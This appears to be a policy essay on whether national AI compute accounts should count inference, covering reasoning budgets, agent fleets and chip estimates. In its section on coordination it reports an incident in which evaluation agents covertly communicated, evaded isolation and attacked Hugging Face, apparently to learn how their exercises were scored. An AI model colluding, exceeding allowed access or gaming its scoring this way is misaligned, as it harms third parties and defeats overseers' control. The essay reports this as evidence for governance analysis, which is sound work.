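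With 100 million tokens per run, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test, and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also downloadable, fell short of Anthropic's still older Sonnet 4.5. On shorter hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four months earlier. When AISI raised the limit on those tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of tasks, each downloadable model still matched the same closed ones, so the larger budget did not close the gap.

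This does not refute Ord, because in his example the weaker model gets far more inference than the stronger one, whereas AISI gave both the same token limit. A company's total spending is also a poor guide to the training compute of one model. But Zhipu's model was only four to seven months behind, and extra inference cannot explain why the gap was so small, since every model had the same limit. Adding inference to a national account would therefore not measure whatever makes up for Zhipu's smaller budget.

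### A few dangerous tasks and a country's total

People who want to count reasoning may be claiming either that it can raise a model's performance on a few dangerous tasks or that it raises the total amount of inference a country performs. The evidence so far supports the first claim, but only the second effect would appear in a national account of inference compute.

In Ord's example, a model with 100 billion active parameters is trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. With 10,000 times as much inference, the model would use 10 million tokens and 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 34 minutes on one H100e running at half its peak 8-bit rate. A thousand tasks of this size would add 0.2 per cent to the training compute. A state using this model would have to run about 500 million such tasks to match the compute of a state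 that had trained a 10^27 FLOP model.

So even if Ord is right that the two states have equally dangerous AI, adding inference FLOP to the account would not correct the error. The prices in AISI's tests also suggest this. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An $85 run is too small for an inspector to find in a country's annual compute. Ord similarly argues that someone who wants a stolen model's help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks and doesn't need to run the model at scale.

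The second claim is also true, but it says much less about risk. Suppose a chatbot's answers become ten times longer because the model now reasons before it replies. The state's inference compute for that service also rises tenfold, whether people are asking about security flaws or holiday plans. The HealthBench result suggests that for some kinds of question the extra tokens achieve almost nothing, yet they would count in full. (On a fixed stock of chips, longer reasoning also leaves room for fewer copies of the model.)

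The amount of inference needed for a given capability also changes quickly. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six tests, newer models used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, accepts that scaling up inference is often the efficient choice for tasks a model can solve, but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. A state could therefore report less inference than the year before even though its models had become better at breaking into networks.

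Very long tasks are a partial exception. If a week of skilled work takes a billion tokens, a thousand such projects on the same 100-billion-parameter model would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what it took to train. That would be noticeable in an account of the state's compute. But a state running that many projects is doing a large amount of work with AI, and the quantity of work is as much a reason to count the compute as the reasoning behind any one answer.

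### Ord's remedies

In the first version of his essay, Ord considered adding inference at deployment to the legal thresholds and saw serious problems with it. A threshold is meant to pick out dangerous models, but the amount of inference depends on how people use them. This is a good objection to a rule about models, but it has less force against a national account, which is supposed to describe what a state does. For inference-time reasoning, the better reason to leave inference out of a national account is that the dangerous uses are too small to show up in the total.

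Ord suggests two other remedies. One is to add a lower training threshold for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. A law might cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus any model above 10^24 FLOP that its developer has built for heavy reasoning. He admits that this makes the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

A lower threshold for reasoning models is practical for a treaty because it needs no record of how a model is used and covers the model from the moment it exists. But setting it 100 times lower implies that reasoning is worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, which is more than most of the evidence supports. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on three tests of mathematics and science, reasoning models perform as well as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. That would justify a lower threshold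 nearer 10^25. The distinction also matters less as more developers train their models to reason. If they all did, the lower threshold would apply to every model. Similarly, giving extra weight to the training compute of reasoning models in a national account would then raise every state's figure by the same factor and leave the shares unchanged.

Ord's other remedy is to judge models by what they can do when testers give them large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to consider inference compute. Caparelli Piochi would make this duty more specific by requiring developers to declare the largest reasoning budget that users can select and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This cannot work the same way for a model that anyone can download, because its users set their own limits. Testers would have to keep raising the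 budget until the score stopped rising, and for the hacking tasks they have often not reached that point.

Even so, capability tests are the better of the two remedies. They measure what people worry about, and they would catch an efficient model with little training compute as well as one that benefits from heavy reasoning. A treaty body could afford them at $85 or less per run, although testing many models on many tasks with several attempts each would cost far more. The body would learn which models become dangerous with heavy reasoning, but not how much any state runs them. It needs to know that only if risk also grows with the amount of work the models do.

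## Deciding whether large agent fleets add risk

An AI agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task, for example by writing a program, running it and reading the result. An agent fleet is many copies of a model doing this at the same time. Longer reasoning on one dangerous task adds very little to a country's annual compute, but a large fleet running all year might add a significant amount. Fleets are therefore a better reason than longer reasoning to count inference, provided that risk grows with fleet size.

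### Copies and compute per copy

The number of copies a country can run depends on its chips and on how much compute each copy needs:

copies running × compute per copy = inference capacity

If each copy of a model needs more compute, the same chips can run fewer copies. Ord applies this to the day a developer finishes training a model. If the model needs 100 times as much inference per task as an equally capable model that relied on more pre-training, the developer can set it to work on only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Ord notes that one could also picture the same number of copies working at a hundredth of the speed, since the total work done each day is the same.

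Total inference compute is the number of copies multiplied by the compute each one uses, so a state that runs a million copies briefly can have the same total as one that runs 10,000 copies for much longer. The length of each run matters for hard tasks. Getting through AISI's simulated company network took at least 30 million tokens, so a million copies that each stopped after one million tokens would probably all have failed.

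Ord also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. A state that can train such a model therefore has the hardware for a large fleet. Counting training compute captures some of the risk from these fleets indirectly, but not the risk from a state that only runs models made elsewhere.

### How many copies the world's chips could run

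Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's newest chips could produce. It covers the 3.4 million Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes all of them sit in racks of 72, about 48,000 racks, and run Kimi K2.6, an openly published Chinese model with 32 billion active parameters. It adjusted its calculation to match 111 real test runs.

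Under those assumptions, the chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens of output a second, depending on how much text the model has to read first. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users will accept. Dividing the total output per second by 35 gives the number of streams, or outputs in progress at once.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output per second | Streams at 35 tokens a second | Streams per rack |
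|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion | about 570 million | about 11,900 |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | about 170 million | about 3,600 |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | about 14 million | about 300 |

The long sessions involve 16 times as much input as general use but leave room for only a fortieth as many streams. The model must process all the input before it starts writing, and then the chips must fetch a stored record of everything that came before each new token. The realistic range for agents is therefore about 14 million to 170 million.

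The true figure could be lower, because leading closed models may need more compute than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, is significantly larger. Many of these chips are also used to train models. The true figure could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out 60 per cent of the world's computing power and assumes every request is processed from scratch, when an agent can often reuse the stored record from its previous step. An agent waiting for a program to finish also produces no tokens, so the same chips can support more agents than streams.

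Hardware tests give a similar figure. The benchmark company Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions on a system to find how many agents it can run at once at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip on this test with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's figure for a typical coding agent works out to about 50 streams per chip. The comparison is rough because the models differ, the chip's maker reported the result, and the test has several minimum speeds, from 30 to 300 tokens a second.

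The same test suggests that H100e is a poor unit for measuring fleets. The GB300 ran about 41 times as many agents as the older H200, which ran only 1.4, although the GB300's peak 8-bit rate is only about 2.5 times as high. Memory may explain part of the gap, since a large model's weights leave little room on an older server for each agent's data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a similar but smaller effect across the world's chips, whose capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two states with the same H100e total could therefore run fleets of very different sizes, so a national account should list the chip models as well as the total.

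### More attempts at harmful tasks

The simplest way for a fleet to add risk is to make more attempts. If each attempt at a harmful task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, 100 attempts give a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, 1,000 give 63 per cent, and 10,000 make it almost certain. Running many copies therefore greatly helps an attacker who needs only one way into a network.

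Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, so if a task is beyond the model, 10,000 copies may all fail for the same reason. Defenders can also learn from early failed attempts and fix a vulnerability before later attempts find it. More attempts help an attacker most when the copies try different approaches or have different targets, as they would if criminals used them against thousands of small businesses.

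Total inference compute is a good measure of this risk only if the harmful share of inference is about the same in every state, and there is no reason to expect that. If one state's companies block requests for help with hacking and another's do not, the same amount of compute will support very different numbers of attacks.

The available evidence on actual harm is limited. According to Epoch AI, polls of American adults in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence against the idea that more inference quickly leads to more attacks on the public. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would probably miss a break-in at a company.

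### Coordination and the Hugging Face incident

Agents can also work together, which makes a fleet more than a collection of separate attempts. The best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the exercises were scored.

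*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the group of agents operated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments because the rest would learn from the results. When one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other work to exploit it.

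The investigators conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. If that is right, a thousand agents that communicate can be more dangerous than a thousand isolated ones using the same compute. The agents also tended to go wrong together. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it.

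The main limit of this evidence is that nobody has repeated the episode with 100 agents or 10,000, so it does not establish how quickly danger grows with the size of a fleet. The agents' coordination also sometimes broke down into conflict. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' account, although it told them of no important removals beyond those they mention. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the investigators' figure of 700 agents.

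Under Epoch AI's model, such an attack might need little compute. At 35 tokens a second each, 1,200 agents would produce 42,000 tokens a second. That would take about a third of a rack with the reading load of a typical coding agent, or about four racks with the load of a long session. Four racks hold about 290 chips, or roughly 730 H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, so the four racks would be about 0.005 per cent of the total.

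This calculation is only illustrative, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the models. CyberScoop reports that the attack relied mainly on an internal model that OpenAI describes only as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol". But even if each agent needed 100 times as much compute as Epoch AI's model implies, the 1,200 agents would have used only about 0.5 per cent of the world's chips for a few days. A fleet can therefore do serious harm without noticeably raising national compute totals.

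Rules about hardware work better here. A single rack of these chips is equivalent to about 180 H100s, and monitoring begins at 16 under MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors would at least know that the rack existed, regardless of how much it added to the country's total.

The incident is also weaker evidence for counting inference than it first appears, because the agents were part of a developer's evaluation, which counts as development compute. An account that left out all inference would still have included them, but exempting evaluations would have excluded them.

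### Faster AI research

A fleet could also add risk by speeding up AI research. Developers would then produce dangerous models sooner, and those models could make still better research agents. MIRI's team would extend controls to inference partly because of this danger.

The companies' own figures suggest that research agents have quickly become common. In September 2026, Anthropic reported running about 30,000 agents at once. It also said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages.

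OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

By October median use had reached $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median grew by 62 per cent between September and October, somewhat slower than the rough monthly doubling that Emberson had estimated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. All these figures are in dollars at list prices, so they could also rise because researchers switched to more expensive models.

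It is much less clear whether the extra agents have sped up AI progress. Agent time at OpenAI rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The same report cites OpenAI's estimate that its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Even if the whole difference is real and due to agents, the elevenfold increase in agent time sped up progress by only about 17 per cent.

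Progress may grow more slowly than agent activity for several reasons. Agents still fail at much of the work. In October they completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that agents do badly become the bottleneck and experiments still need compute. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a more general limit proposed by Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics. In many models of technological growth, doubling the number of virtual researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell argues that these models leave out how hard it is to divide research into parts, coordinate them and put the results back together.

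Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts had predicted. This is evidence against the forecasts, but the agents were still improving. An effect on research could also be slow to appear, because a model released in October reflects months of earlier work. The evidence so far does not show that large research fleets have brought a sustained acceleration, but assuming that they never will would be risky.

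Research fleets may also use little compute. Under Epoch AI's model, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need about eight racks if each read as much as a typical coding agent, or about 100 if each read as much as an agent in a long session. A hundred racks are roughly 18,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.12 per cent of the world's stock in January 2026.

Judging by token prices, the true figure appears to be higher. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys a coding agent about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, so $2,400 would buy about 40 million. The simple calculation, 5.7 agent-workdays at 35 tokens a second, gives less than 6 million. This comparison is very rough because it mixes one company's prices with another's usage, and a median with what seems to be an average. If it is about right, research agents use several times as much compute as the simple calculation implies.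 If they used ten times as much, Anthropic's fleet would need about 1 per cent of the world's stock of compute. That would be noticeable in an account of a single company but easy to overlook in one for the United States.

### Charging a state for useful work

The main objection to counting fleets is that most inference is harmless and much of it is useful. If every FLOP of inference counted, a state would look more dangerous whenever its hospitals, schools and businesses used AI more. Epoch AI notes that Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, roughly a quarter of one estimate of the world total, and that summaries of search results probably account for much of this. Such summaries seem unlikely to add to global risk.

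Some inference reduces risk. OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, and agents that find security flaws can help defenders fix them. Simply totaling a state's inference compute would count this work toward the state's contribution to risk.

States could answer the objection by counting only internal inference. This would include most of the research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic and exclude nearly all ordinary adoption. It would also exclude a lot of compute, since Epoch AI reports that the leading AI companies do not use much of the world's supply, although the shares used by OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing.

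The weakness of this approach is that a fleet can do AI research without belonging to the model's developer. A laboratory could download an open model and run thousands of copies to design a better one, which would count as external inference. This could matter because Epoch AI finds that the best open models are only six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. A developer could also move its research agents to a separate company and bill it as a customer. The account would need a separate line for AI research, whoever developed the model. Internal inference would still exclude fleets that criminals run as customers.

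Another option is to count inference only when the model is highly capable, as judged by tests for dangerous abilities. That would cover both research agents and attackers, whoever runs them, but leave out most search summaries and simple chatbots, which can run on smaller models. It would also reflect restrictions that a total could miss. In August 2026, OpenAI placed new security limits on Astra, its most capable model at the time. In the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but the allocation to other models rose enough to make up about 85 per cent of the difference, so the total barely changed. Those chips were used for development, but the same shift could happen with inference.

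This does not fully answer the objection, because people also use the most capable models for the most valuable work. A hospital that relies on one would still add to its country's figure. The capability threshold would also have to rise over time. If it stayed at the level of today's best models, the models behind ordinary services would pass it within a few years, and nearly all inference compute would be counted again.

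Of the two approaches, counting by capability fits the evidence better, because misuse and coordinated attacks both depend on what a model can do, whoever runs it. Agents doing AI research are a reason to add some extra weight for the type of work, since counting FLOP alone would probably give that research too little. OpenAI asked its research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent. If the agents used 5 per cent of the team's compute, an invented figure, each FLOP they used would be worth about six ordinary ones to the researchers. This measures usefulness and only indirectly danger, but the two are closely connected for agents whose job is to build stronger models.

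## Estimating how much of a country's compute runs inference

Counting inference makes sense only if someone can estimate how much each state runs. This requires finding out how many AI chips a country has, who uses them, and how much of that use is inference. The public evidence gets weaker at each step.

### How many chips a country has

Estimates of the world's stock of AI compute start from chip sales. Epoch AI tracks the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which it says account for the large majority of global AI computing capacity. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), these companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Because buyers need time to install the chips, about 16 million H100e were working at that date if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

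Customs records and domestic production data show roughly where the chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reproduces yearly figures from the same data. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, so counting chips instead of computing power would almost double its apparent share.

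Smuggling makes China's total much less certain than the American one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The low figure comes from indictments and investigative reporting and equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of roughly 1.2 million and a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million. Epoch AI also found a gap in trade statistics, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

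Other estimates also count chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a stated accuracy of only a factor of ten. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report from October 2026, cites a newer estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That estimate is 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million in foreign clouds.

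All these figures go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the figure a state reported for its stock in January could be far off by December.

### Turning electricity into chips

Knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to tell who uses them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but they rent much of it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

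In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of what five leading American developers use, in its AI Chip Users explorer. The best documented is OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of electrical power. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out how to convert the last figure into H100e:

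1. Start with 1,900 megawatts (MW), and allow for up to 50 MW of rounding in either direction.
2. Decide what the figure measures. Epoch AI thinks it is 90 per cent likely to be IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Otherwise it includes cooling and other overheads, and the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also allows for error in the figure itself, with a slight lean upwards. The result is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90 per cent interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.
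3. Work out which chips the power runs. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
4. Divide each type's share of the power by the power one chip needs. An H100 needs 1,275 watts including its part of the server, and a newer GB200 needs 1,833. Epoch AI adds about 14 per cent to both for other equipment.
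5. Convert each type to H100e and add them up. The total is 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

How much compute a given amount of power can run depends on the mix of chips, because newer chips do more per watt. If OpenAI had only H100s, 1,950 MW would run about 1.34 million of them. The same power would run only 930,000 GB200s, but each GB200 equals 2.53 H100s, so the total would be 2.36 million H100-equivalents. A treaty body that knew a site's power but not its chips could therefore be wrong about its compute by a factor of almost two.

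Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time, close to that estimate. For the end of 2024, the two methods agree less well, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. The table lists rounded figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and the main basis for each.

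| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90 per cent interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A rough estimate of its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A power estimate from its rival OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A rough estimate of its share of Meta's chips |
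| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its known data centres |

Epoch AI knows the size of Google's fleet fairly well, but its interval for DeepMind's share of that fleet runs from 32 to 67 per cent. The corresponding range for Meta's AI lab is 33 to 81 per cent. The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors that puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference.

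### What the leading developers use them for

Epoch AI divides each developer's compute into research and development (R&D) and inference. At OpenAI, R&D took about $8 billion in 2025, about half of the company's compute spending, which Epoch AI treats as about 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. In 2024, R&D took more than half. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

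Google has not published how DeepMind's compute is split between R&D and inference. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for R&D, or 63 per cent of its total. It bases this on the size of a spending line, mostly for shared AI research, reported by Google's parent, Alphabet. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 per cent of all of Google's compute. Using Epoch AI's median estimate of Google's working chips, that would be 1.37 million H100e, or 87 per cent of DeepMind's total. Both estimates suggest that inference used the smaller share, but they differ too much to show how much smaller.

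The published splits are in dollars, so they match the split in chips only if an hour of H100e costs the same for inference as for other uses. If a company served customers on older, cheaper chips, inference would take up a larger share of its hardware than of its compute spending.

R&D includes more than training finished models. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of released models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Subtracting the training compute of a country's released models from its total compute would therefore overestimate inference. For example, if half of OpenAI's total, or 870,000 H100e, were used for development at half the chips' peak rate, it would perform about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, which is 2,700 times the European threshold for a single model. This method would count most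 of that compute as inference.

R&D also includes some inference. Under the categories defined earlier, rollouts and synthetic data count as development compute, but a developer's research agents count as internal inference, and the published splits don't separate these agents from the rest of R&D. Epoch AI's "inference" is therefore close to external inference alone. Leaving out research agents probably mattered less in 2025 than it does now, because researchers use them much more. At OpenAI, the spending that puts a researcher in the top tenth of users more than doubled between September and October 2026.

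The inference share probably rose in 2026, at least at Anthropic. The company's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, while its compute spending reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters. If each dollar of revenue required as much inference as before, inference grew faster than total compute and its share rose. Revenue is only a rough guide, though, because Anthropic may also have earned more from each unit of compute. The OpenAI figures also suggest a rising share, but they cover one company in two years, too little to project a trend from.

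### What everyone else uses them for

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 per cent of the world's working chips if installation takes three months and 51 per cent if it takes six. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the total. So even if we knew exactly how much of their compute runs inference, we still wouldn't know the share for about half or more of the world's AI compute.

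Some of the rest runs recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Commentators on a podcast estimated that these systems used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's chips in mid-2025. The models are large, and Meta trains some of them on thousands of chips. They also make trillions of recommendations a day, which is inference. Meta doesn't publish how their compute is split between training and inference. Google has similar needs, since its advertising business brings in about as much revenue as Meta's.

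Cloud customers use another large part. About half of Google's machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Some of that runs Google's own Gemini models for companies, and some goes to outsiders such as Anthropic, whose chips are already in the table. The remaining customers include smaller AI developers, firms that run openly published models, and users of AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Nobody has published how much of their computation is inference.

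People often claim that inference takes two-thirds of all AI compute. A national account needs the share of chips in use at a stated date, which can differ from the share of spending or a forecast. The developers' figures can be used to test the claim for 2025. OpenAI's half is the highest published inference share among the five. If the five together used 45 per cent of the world's chips and all matched OpenAI, 80 per cent of everybody else's chips would have to run inference for the world to reach two-thirds. If the five's inference share was only 40 per cent, everybody else's would have to be 88 per cent. Both are possible, given the volume of recommendations and searches, but the public evidence doesn't establish either.

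### Why H100e misstates inference capacity

H100e is also an imperfect unit for dividing chips between uses, because it measures only how fast a chip can do arithmetic. That speed determines how quickly a model reads a prompt. But when a model writes a reply, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so writing speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processors.

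Epoch AI estimated how long Kimi K2.6 would spend on arithmetic and on moving data on a rack of 72 GB200 chips handling 100 requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. If the hardware ran at its theoretical limits, reading would take about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of moving data. Writing would take no more than about 50 milliseconds of arithmetic but more than 900 milliseconds of moving data. In real tests, chips reached about 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed but only about 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth, which makes memory an even tighter limit.

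Operators can read new prompts while the memory is busy with earlier replies. They can also serve more requests at once, so that each read from memory serves more of them. In Epoch AI's model, arithmetic becomes the limit again at around 870 simultaneous requests of this size, but at only 130 if each prompt has 25,000 tokens. Whether H100e is a fair measure therefore depends on the mix of requests. SemiAnalysis points out that very long conversations add another constraint, because the stored record of each one takes up memory and may have to spill over to slower storage.

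In November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative unit, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already stored and about 1,000 new ones to process. The index accounts for arithmetic, memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips. It is the unit behind the growth figure mentioned earlier, in which agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

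The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains the difference. Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up 50 per cent of the world's computing power in mid-2026 but 73 per cent of its capacity for agents. One GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, from the previous generation, but about 2.5 times the computing power. So a million H100e of GB300s could run about three times as many agents as a million H100e of H200s. Because export controls are meant to keep the newest chips out of China, an account in H100e would tend to understate the American share of the world's capacity to run agents.

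The index leaves out software quality, and when Epoch AI tested it on Kimi K3, a newer model, GB300 chips delivered only about half the predicted output. It is also built around one kind of workload, long agent sessions, so a state that mainly serves short questions would have reason to object to it. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from May, used requests that the chips had to process from scratch and found capacity growing only 3.4-fold a year. Artificial Analysis offers a third option, agents per megawatt of measured power, which would fit data such as OpenAI's power disclosures. But this measure depends on which model the agents run and how fast they have to respond.

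Anyone can still calculate H100e from a specification sheet, so a national account could keep it for the size of the stock and add the index for capacity to run agents. The gap between the two measures may also grow more slowly from now on, since Epoch AI expects a 2.2-fold gain per chip from the GB300 to Nvidia's next generation, compared with an eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300.

### A range for the United States

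The United States is the easiest large state to estimate, because all five developers are American and most of the world's chips are there. The table shows estimates of how much of the US chip stock was running inference at the end of 2025. Its columns combine the values that give a low, middle or high inference share.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips working worldwide (million H100e) | 12 | 14 | 16 |
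| Share in the United States | 65% | 69% | 72% |
| Chips working in the United States (million H100e) | 7.8 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| Share of these used by the five developers | 75% | 55% | 40% |
| Inference share at the five developers | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Inference share of all other chips | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| **Share of American chips running inference** | **33%** | **51%** | **74%** |
| **Chips running inference (million H100e)** | **2.5** | **5.0** | **8.5** |

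The first row is Epoch AI's range for installation times. The middle value in the second row comes from the yearly import shares and Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock tripled in 2025. About a third of the chips therefore arrived before 2025, when the share was roughly 62 per cent, and the rest arrived when it was 72 per cent. The fourth row assumes that between 4.6 and 5.9 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100e were in the United States. The high value in the fifth row is OpenAI's split, and the others are lower because Anthropic and DeepMind seem to have used more of their compute for R&D. The values for all other chips are deliberately wide guesses that no published figure supports.

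The last formula is simple. If the five developers use a share L of the country's chips, and the inference shares are a for them and b for everyone else, the national share is

L × a + (1 − L) × b.

The middle column gives 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.65, or 51 per cent. The values are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle than near either end.

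Most of the uncertainty comes from chips that AI developers don't use, because least is known about them. Raising the guessed inference share for those chips from 40 to 90 per cent raises the national share from 40 to 63 per cent, while raising the developers' own inference share from 30 to 50 per cent raises it only from 46 to 57 per cent. Data from cloud companies and the owners of recommender systems would therefore improve the estimate more than further disclosures from OpenAI would.

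Research agents would add little to the middle estimate. If they ran on a tenth of the five developers' R&D chips, this internal inference would add about three percentage points to the national share.

These estimates count chips, but a national account might record computation instead. An earlier example assumed that chips reach 40 per cent of their peak rate in training and 10 per cent when they generate text. With those invented figures, the 51 per cent of American chips that run inference would perform only 21 per cent of the country's FLOP. Chips that spend more of their time reading prompts would exceed 10 per cent of their peak rate, so inference's real share of computation is probably between 21 and 51 per cent. A government could truthfully report FLOP if it wanted a low figure for inference, or chips if it wanted a high one.

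### Whether the split differs between countries

If every state used the same fraction of its compute for inference, counting inference would raise every state's total by the same factor and leave their shares unchanged. Whether the fractions differ therefore matters at least as much as the exact fraction for any one state.

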